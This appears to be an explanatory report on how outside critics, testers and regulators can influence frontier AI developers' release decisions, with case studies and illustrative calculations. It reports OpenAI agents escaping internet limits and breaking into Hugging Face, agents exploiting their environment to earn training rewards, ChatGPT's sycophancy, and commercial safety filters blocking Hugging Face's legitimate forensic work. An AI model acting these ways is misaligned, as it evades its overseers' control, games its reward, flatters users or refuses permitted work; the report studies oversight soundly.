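# How far outside critics of AI risk can influence developers' release decisions

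## How release decisions are made and who stands outside them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose AI models, test them, and decide who may use them. Outside critics have warned that some models could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks with or without a person directing them. These critics include academics, journalists, campaign groups, ordinary users and specialist testing organisations, and none of them has authority over a release. They can change a release decision only by changing what the people in charge believe or the consequences those people face for going ahead.

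### The stages of a release

A release is a series of choices. A developer first lets its own staff use a model. It may then offer the model to selected customers, and later to everyone (general availability). Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer can delay any of these steps. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict it or switch it off overnight, but it cannot recall copies of published weights.

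OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check, which would require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company was still writing the rules for this.

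Limited access has become a separate stage of release. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in the same tier. OpenAI had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

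Critics who wait for a launch miss the internal stage, when developers test and use a model before releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Gomez, Buick and colleagues had already observed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that third-party checks largely did not cover the risks of internal use before deployment.

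### Who decides

Each of the three companies publishes a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the lower of its two danger levels, High, needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the higher level, Critical, also needs them during development. The framework applies to ordinary launches, the release of weights, and internal use of a markedly more capable agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own).

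Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or more evidence is needed. If it has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends deployment, further evaluation or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision.

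The advisory group has less power than this sequence suggests. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair, can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group. Only the board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process for it. OpenAI described the group's role even more loosely in its November 2026 account, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A spokesperson told TNW that the specialists on each type of risk report to the head of safety, while disputing a newspaper report behind the article's headline (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

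OpenAI also writes the standard that it applies. Its 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards the Critical level would require, and the company promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model at that level in cybersecurity and set out its safeguards in the same post. A few weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that the company was preparing a new version of the whole framework. This isn't necessarily improper, since nobody could have written good rules for Astra in early 2025. But it means OpenAI can change the rules that critics try to hold it to.

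Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, although an earlier version committed it to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. The company publishes Risk Reports, in which it makes its case on whether a model's benefits to the world justify the dangers. An earlier version of the policy also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic describes its present governance commitments as similar.

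The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in electing Anthropic's board, and Anthropic intended its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is a real opening for critics, because people who should not profit from a launch can now call in outsiders, though these powers do not let the Trust veto the launch.

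Google DeepMind is part of Google, which has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code requires a signatory to make someone responsible for checking how it manages severe risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. These requirements don't specify who approves a given model.

### How firmly the frameworks provide for outside evaluation

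The frameworks all mention outside evaluators but let the developer decide when to use them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has outside parties conduct evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

OpenAI considers whether outside testers are available only after it has judged that a deployment warrants deeper testing. Its advisory group "may" seek independent opinions on the evidence before it. The company also "may solicit" input from outside experts under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic goes somewhat further in one case. Once its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress, it plans to submit its Risk Reports to at least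 one credible and disinterested outside reviewer. For Risk Reports in general, it "aims" for such review.

Loose wording has some merit, because qualified testers are scarce and a company that had to commission an outside test for every minor update might settle for a shallow one. Companies can also do more than their frameworks require. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work with a developer's internal systems and staff, although its framework did not oblige it to. But if a company in a hurry skips outside testing before a launch, a critic can call the choice unwise but will struggle to show that the company broke its word. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique that welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, makes a related complaint about the safeguards: with no stated level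 of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Access and power among outsiders

Outsiders differ in their access to a model and their influence over its release, and they seldom have both.

| Outsiders | What they can usually see | What they can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Users, journalists, campaign groups | The product on sale and the developer's published documents | Publicise problems, stop buying |
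| Academic researchers | The same, plus any special access the developer grants | Publish findings |
| Contracted testers | A model before launch, on agreed terms | Report to the developer, and to the public if the contract allows |
| Embedded assessors | Internal models, code, training data, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Report to the developer and publish; no vote on the release |
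| Large customers and investors | Mostly what the company tells them | Withhold money |
| Regulators, state lawyers, courts | Little at first, more where the law lets them demand it | Penalise, and in some cases forbid |

The people in the middle rows know the most, but only because they have been given access. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, pointed out that whoever grants access can in effect veto the scrutiny. They noted that a developer can also control who the evaluators are, what they are paid, which questions they may ask, and whom they may tell. Evaluators who expect to need access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

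The last row shows the opposite combination. In November 2026, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control. A state can sue without having inside access to the company. In the same week, OpenAI announced that its four embedded assessors would see material including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and monitoring systems. Those assessors can find out far more than a plaintiff knows at the start of a case, but they cannot stop anything.

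### Four conditions for changing a release

For a criticism to change a release it has to meet four conditions, and it can fail on any one of them.

- **Evidence.** The critic needs facts about the model in question, and fails when the decisive facts are in internal test results that only the developer holds.
- **Credibility.** The decision-makers, or people they must answer to, have to believe the critic, and they may not if the critic lacks expertise or seems to have a stake in the answer.
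- **Timing.** The warning has to come while the choice is still open, and a correct finding about published weights comes too late to recall them.
- **Leverage.** Ignoring the criticism has to cost the developer something in customers, investment, legal exposure or staff, or else the company can agree with every word and launch anyway.

Anderljung and colleagues drew up a comparable list of requirements for good outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Most of these concern evidence and credibility. They counted time as a resource and recommended at least six months of outside testing before deployment, about what GPT-4 had received. That seems hard to reconcile with the pace of the industry, since Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases. The list does not include leverage as a separate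 requirement, and a developer could ignore sound findings from scrutiny that met all six.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how evidence and leverage work on the same decision. It is an illustration, and no company claims to decide this way. Suppose that a developer holds a model back when

p × L + C > B

Here p is the developer's estimate of the chance that the release leads to serious harm, and L is the part of the resulting loss that the developer would bear. C is the penalty outsiders can impose on the developer for ignoring them, and B is what it gains by releasing now instead of later.

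Let B be $100 million, L $2 billion, p 1% and C zero. The expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. This is well below $100 million, so the developer releases.

Critics can change the result in two ways. They can bring evidence that raises p above 5%, which pushes the expected loss past $100 million, or they can leave the developer's estimate alone and raise C above $80 million. They can also combine the two. If evidence raises p to 3%, the expected loss is $60 million, and more than $40 million in lost contracts or legal exposure is then enough. Critics' credibility affects p, because p is the developer's own estimate and won't change if the developer doesn't believe the finding. Timing affects both B and C, since a company that has announced a date and signed up customers has more to lose by waiting.

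The rule treats release as a yes-or-no decision, but developers can also release a model in stages. Suppose a launch to vetted customers only would earn $70 million of the $100 million and cut p to 0.25%. The developer then expects a net $65 million from the limited launch, against $80 million from the full one. Critics who can add a cost of just over $15 million to the full launch make the limited one more attractive. Stopping the release altogether would take far more. With figures like these, outside pressure would probably narrow releases more often than prevent them.

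L counts only the developer's own loss, and that omission matters more than any of these numbers because most of the harm from a serious accident or attack would fall on other people. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the total harm is $200 billion and the developer's share is still $2 billion, then at a probability of 1% the expected harm to everyone is $2 billion, twenty times the developer's gain, but a developer following the rule would still release. It would release at any probability up to 5%, although the expected total harm exceeds its gain once the probability passes 0.05%. B is incomplete too, since it omits the model's benefits to its users, so the comparison does not prove that such a release would be wrong. It does show that a developer can estimate the danger honestly, follow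 its own interest without error, and still release a model that the people exposed to the danger would have wanted it to hold back.

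## What developers know that outside critics do not

A critic trying to convince a developer that its model is more dangerous than it thinks knows far less about the model than the developer does. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the companies building the most capable systems have good access to information about the risks, and that governments, other developers and independent experts also need this information but largely depend on the companies to report it.

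### What stays inside the company

Outsiders can study a model once it is on sale, but the developer also has unreleased models and versions of its commercial models with the safeguards switched off. In its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had been testing its models without the classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) that it uses in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. A customer who tried the same tasks on the public version would probably have run into refusals, and might have concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

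Training data and methods are even harder to see from outside. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, according to OpenAI's own investigation, its agents increasingly learned during one training run to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. One agent, asked to recreate a program, exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward for completing the task. An outsider might catch the finished model doing something similar, but wouldn't know that training had encouraged it and would struggle to tell whether it was a one-off or a habit.

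The developer also holds logs of how people use its products, records of incidents and near misses, and the results of its internal tests, including those a model failed. Outsiders see some of this in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observed that readers can rarely learn from such public information the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Readers therefore have trouble telling whether a model that appears to have a clean record really has one.

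Developers mostly do not disclose even how long they use a model internally before releasing it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, the company was evaluating a model from the same family as Astra on 19 July, several weeks before it announced Astra's danger rating in September. This is only a rough indication of how long Astra was in internal use, because OpenAI described the July model as distinct from Astra, with different post-training (the later phase of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour), and did not intend to release it.

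The model mainly responsible for the break-in was also for internal use only. A few OpenAI staff used it for research, and it was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's commercial model at the time. Outside testers have no launch to prepare for when a model is only used internally.

### Three types of access

How much of this gap an evaluator can close depends on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several types of access and explains which tests each one allows.

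| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send inputs, see outputs | Run standard tests, write attacks by hand, try attacks that worked on other models | That a failure exists, if a test triggers it |
| White-box: inspect and modify the model's internal workings | Calculate which inputs will make the model fail, study its internal representations, retrain it | How badly it can behave at worst, which abilities lie dormant, and sometimes that a particular failure is unlikely |
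| Outside-the-box: see information about the model | Read the training methods, data, code, internal test results and deployment details | Where a problem came from, how the developer responded, and what to test next |

Without further assumptions, black-box testing cannot guarantee how a system will behave on untried inputs, however many queries the evaluator makes. The evaluator also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal might come from either. If the developer knows the test questions in advance, it can correct the model's answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, since language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those decisions.

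An evaluator with white-box access can use the model's weights to calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output, and follow those calculations towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing at inputs. The evaluator can also retrain the model slightly. Developers try to train dangerous abilities out of their models, but a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back, which matters a great deal if the weights leak or the developer plans to publish them.

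Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. A black-box tester can compare many answers and report that they look alike. A white-box tester can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and see whether the classifier can distinguish users who had revealed themselves as conservative from those who had revealed themselves as liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. It isn't proof, because the information might be there in a form the classifier missed, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

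Outside-the-box access ranges from a short summary of the model to the full records of its training and testing. It can save an evaluator months. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer ran can spend the time on others, and one who knows that the company took a shortcut in training has a good idea where to look first. It is also the only one of the three kinds of access that shows what the developer knew and how it responded. A critic who wants to show that a company ignored a danger needs documents, which access to the weights does not provide.

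Outsiders with black-box access can still find failures in a model. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, came from people who developed them on an open model, whose weights they had, and then tried them on the closed ones. But finding failures this way does little to help an evaluator establish that a model is safe.

In early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of the leading closed models had been black-box, meaning that auditors could only send the model requests, with at most a limited set of documents to consult. Charnock and colleagues found in September 2026 that most outside evaluations still tested models through an API, an interface for sending requests from another program. Some evaluators had received versions without safeguards, or models still in internal use. Versions without safeguards let evaluators measure what the model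 can do instead of what its filters stop, but access is still black-box if evaluators can only send requests.

Developers reasonably object that deeper access could leak weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that an evaluator could run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model, or could work in a secure room on its premises. They suspect developers also resist because deeper access might expose poor performance or careless risk management, and bring embarrassment or legal liability.

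### Why outsiders miss rare failures

A small calculation gives a sense of how much the volume of evidence matters. Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 100,000, at random, and that an outside tester runs 3,000 trials. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The developer, with logs of 10 million sessions, should have about 100 cases on file.

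The tester will most likely see no failures, and then has to decide what that implies about the true failure rate, r. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)^n. For small r, this is close to e^(−rn), which drops to about 5% when r is 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, a shortcut called the rule of three.

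After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the true rate in this example. An accurate report of "no failures in 3,000 trials" would still be compatible with 10,000 failures in 10 million sessions. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, a tester would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use, but skilled testers aim at weak points. They may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would hit once a year. They may also aim at the wrong points and find fewer failures than random testing would.

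A developer's logs give it an advantage over outside critics only if someone recognises the failures in them. If a log of about 10 million sessions contains 100 real failures, monitoring software might catch all of them but also wrongly flag one harmless session in 1,000. Staff would then have to find the 100 real failures among roughly 10,000 false alarms, so the company may not know about a failure that its own logs record.

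### How much a warning should count

When a critic raises the alarm, the developer has to decide how seriously to take the warning. Suppose that before hearing from anyone, the developer sees a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that releasing it would lead to serious harm. Suppose also that the critic warns about 90% of dangerous models. How informative the warning is then depends mostly on how often the critic also warns about safe models.

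If 10 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, a critic who warns about 9 of them and 30% of the 990 safe ones will issue 9 correct warnings and 297 false ones. A warning from this critic raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 3%. A second critic who catches as many dangerous models but warns about only 2% of the safe ones will issue about 20 false warnings, so a warning from this critic raises the chance to about 31%.

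In the decision rule from the previous section, the developer gains $100 million by releasing now and would bear $2 billion of the loss from a serious accident. If the chance of an accident is 3%, its expected loss is about $59 million, so it releases despite the first critic's warning. If the chance is 31%, the expected loss is about $625 million, so it holds the model back. With these figures, the developer releases despite a warning if the critic warns about more than roughly 17% of safe models.

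A tester who reports no failures in 3,000 trials gives the developer no reason to hold back the release, even if the model has the rare failure described above. Limited access can also hurt the critic's credibility. A critic who has only the system card can do little to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and so must either warn about nearly every model or keep quiet.

Warnings from several mediocre critics can in principle be as informative as a warning from one good critic. If two critics of the first kind reached their warnings independently, the chance of danger would rise to about 8%, enough to stop the release. But critics often read the same system card and one another's posts, and when they do, the second warning adds very little information.

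All of this assumes that the developer knows each critic's record, which is hard to establish. If a developer fixes a problem because of a warning, no accident follows, and the warning later looks like a false alarm. A developer that wants to launch also has an interest in treating every critic as the first kind.

### How firms manage what others learn

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall argue that the companies are partly responsible for creating the information gap. They looked at how tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical firms handled evidence about their products, and identified four kinds of practice that could make AI risks harder to manage.

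Information generation is the earliest stage, where a firm influences which research is done and how. For example, a developer that never checks whether a model can evade its monitors has no bad result to disclose or hide. Information visibility is about who sees the results that exist, including people inside the firm. A finding that stays with one team may never reach the executives who decide on the release.

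Firms can also try to influence perceived credibility, meaning how other people interpret the evidence and whether they trust it. It can be hard to say when ordinary public relations becomes something worse. In July, after Reuters reported that OpenAI had been slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, a company spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies". She did not respond to a request to describe them, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times. She may well have been right, but readers had no way to check.

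The fourth practice is to avoid or limit acknowledging that a risk exists. For example, an AI company could call a test result inconclusive when accepting it would oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a launch.

In terms of the four conditions, the first two practices deprive critics of evidence, and the third damages their credibility. Refusing to acknowledge a risk uses up critics' time, because the developer can go ahead with the launch while the argument continues.

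Ezell and Bucknall list seven groups of remedies, including changes to liability, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory experiments. They don't all address the same problem. Limits on confidentiality could reveal results that a company already has, but if the company chose not to run an experiment, somebody has to require it or let outsiders run it. The list also includes wider legal privileges, which seems odd because privileges can keep information secret. One plausible reason is that staff will investigate a suspected danger more freely if their notes can't be used against the company in court.

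The evidence that AI companies deliberately conceal incidents is hard to judge. In its coverage of California's lawsuit over the attacks, Reuters noted that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Late disclosure could mean that a company hid a breakout or that it failed to notice it.

### The Hugging Face breach

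OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face found out before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and shut it down. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was behind it. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, since the agents came from OpenAI's own internal tests.

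The next day, according to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, and staff saw no connection with the news from Hugging Face.

On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI obtained evidence that its own agents had probably carried it out. Its staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' probable role on 21 July.

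Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the activity itself. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered it internally. *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, a Hindustan Times article relaying Reuters, cited two people who said that OpenAI realised its responsibility only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. The technical report is consistent with both accounts, since OpenAI's own alert started the search and Hugging Face's evidence helped to identify what the search had found. Accounts also differ, to a lesser extent, on dates. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other sources told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, perhaps because they did not count a customer's enquiry.

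OpenAI had received earlier warnings from its own systems. Sabin reported that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

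Hindustan Times relayed accounts from four people familiar with OpenAI's training process, who said that the company often ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to monitor the resulting data. The difficulty is much like finding 100 real failures among 10,000 false alarms. Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and a company that halted its tests at every alert would get little done.

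In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been active even earlier, taking over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and sending oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he and other researchers thought the agents had been testing the network for ways in, but saw no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. The researchers said the probing seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described.

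Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the activity in May. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. He reached his conclusion two months after the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to examine its agents' behaviour, also reached theirs afterwards. These outsiders were good at establishing what had happened, but none of them was in a position to stop the attack.

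A developer that reports seeing no sign of a problem may be sincere and still be wrong, so outside critics have good reason to ask how it checked. They also can't assume that the developer has already found the decisive evidence and that a leak or a court order would reveal it, because some of that evidence exists only in logs that no one has read.

### What outsiders may know better

The people an AI system affects sometimes have facts that its developer lacks. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, a problem that laboratory tests were unlikely to reveal. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A developer that looked only at the number of blocked requests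 could easily have counted these refusals as successes. Hugging Face said that it was not arguing against safeguards, and told the companies concerned about its experience.

Security specialists also see attacks across many organisations. Tom Hegel, a threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne, reviewed Wiedermann-Moeller's findings and saw that they matched the agents' known behaviour. OpenAI had far more data about its agents, but Hegel and Wiedermann-Moeller could examine what those agents had done on someone else's systems.

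In biology, developers often lack the practical judgment to interpret what a model produces. They can collect thousands of its answers about dangerous pathogens, but deciding whether those answers would help a novice takes someone who knows which steps are in every textbook and which ones people struggle with in the lab. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share key safety information with independent experts in universities and civil society, who would then advise both developers and governments. This makes sense because outside biologists need to see the model's answers before they can help developers interpret them. Developers also employ their own biologists, so the advantage of outside experts is their breadth and independence, which will vary by company.

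Outsiders may also be the first to learn of harm to users. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and individuals have also sued. A developer with the full conversation on file may be able to rebut some of these allegations. But the file usually ends when the user closes the window. Relatives, doctors or the police may know what the person did next, and the developer may not hear of it unless one of them gets in touch.

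## Public criticism without privileged access

Most people who criticise an AI model have seen only the product and the documents its developer publishes. How much weight their criticism deserves depends on what they claim.

### Three kinds of claim

Anyone with an account can check product claims, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or produces an illegal image, and other people can repeat the check. Inside claims, such as whether safeguards hold while staff use a model internally, can be settled only with the developer's own systems and records. Process claims concern the developer's conduct, such as whether it broke a promise, published no system card, or hired an evaluator with a stake in the result. Critics can often establish process claims from public documents without using the model.

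The controversy over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, involved a claim about the product, a claim about the company's process, and a question that required inside information. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress real people in photos, including children. Anyone who saw the images on X could confirm this. The article also says that X's three risk reports never assessed Grok. Readers can check the reports, but they can't rule out that X made an assessment and kept it private. Britain's media regulator sent X legally binding requests for information to help determine why its precautions had failed, which outsiders couldn't establish from public evidence (Ofcom, *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*, 2026).

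### Should critics defer to developers?

One can reasonably argue that critics without inside knowledge should defer to developers. A developer's staff can see everything their critics see, plus test results, logs and training records that critics can't. Because the developer is reasoning from more evidence, an outsider who disagrees is probably missing something.

The argument doesn't work for product claims. If a chatbot has produced an illegal image, nothing in the developer's private data can show that it hasn't. The data can show how often it happens, and critics need some caution about frequency, because ten alarming screenshots might come from ten attempts or from ten thousand.

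The argument for deferring to developers is much stronger for claims that depend on inside information, but it depends on the developer having looked for the problem and being willing to report what it finds. For a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had probably carried it out, so anyone who deferred to the company that week was relying on people who were unaware of the attack.

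An outsider can weigh a developer's reassurance the same way a developer weighs a critic's warning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a developer correctly calls the other 900 safe. If its staff also recognise and report 90 of the dangerous models, the developer will reassure the public about 910 models, of which 10, or about 1%, will be dangerous. If staff recognise and report only 40, it will reassure the public about 960 models, of which 60, or about 6%, will be dangerous. Both figures are below the outsider's starting estimate of 10%, so even the less reliable developer's reassurance is some evidence of safety. Outsiders seldom know which kind of developer they are dealing with, so it makes more sense for them to ask how the company checked than to take its word or insist that it must be wrong.

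A critic could also accept a developer's estimate of the danger and still object to the release, because the critic disagrees with the developer about how much risk a company may impose on others. The developer has no special expertise on that question, and most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

Critics have little reason to defer to a developer on process claims, such as whether it published a promised report on time, because both can check the promise and the date. These claims prove less than critics sometimes want, though, since whether a company publishes its reports on time doesn't show whether its model is safe. They are also hard to make when the company promised only to consult outsiders "as appropriate".

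### How a public finding reaches the decision

Users have the most direct route, because developers track complaints, ratings and cancelled subscriptions. Journalists mainly influence developers through other people. A story may alert a regulator, worry an investor, or reach an executive whose staff had not reported the problem. Business customers have their own reputations and legal duties, and can often switch to a rival. Regulators can demand answers and impose fines if a law covers the harm.

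When a developer fixes a fault after bad publicity, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the finding raised the developer's own estimate of the danger or only added pressure to fix a fault it already knew about.

### Actionable Auditing

Researchers have measured the effect of public criticism unusually carefully for an older technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++). Their study, *Gender Shades*, needed only the black-box access that any paying customer has. They had a better set of test photos than others did, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

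Gender Shades borrowed its method of disclosure from computer security, where researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. The three companies it audited received the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the study in February 2018, and the published version named all three. Because it named competitors together, each had to worry that another would fix the fault first.

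In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) then examined whether the publicity had worked. In August 2018 they repeated the test on the three named products and added one product each from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
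|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men barely changed. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

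The comparison suggests naming companies made a difference, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The named companies made most of their progress on the group the study had singled out, which looks like a response to the study, but that group also had the most room for improvement. The size of the improvement also depended on which answers were counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own replication of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji found 16.97%, because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

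Later work has found that companies tend to fix what outsiders test. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. It raised the possibility that audits push companies to improve only on the tasks they cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

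Public audits have occasionally led a company to give up a system instead of improving it. Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a photo to show in a preview, and outside researchers found that it favoured white faces. Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the algorithm for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). The larger retreat was in facial recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. By then civil rights groups and politicians had been citing the audit *Gender Shades* for two years, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial justice. The audit probably gave campaigners better arguments, but it probably would not have ended those sales without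 the protests.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the chatbot had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

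OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released. The company's automated tests had good results, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, but some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process included no test for it, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the favourable test results. It relied on the test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

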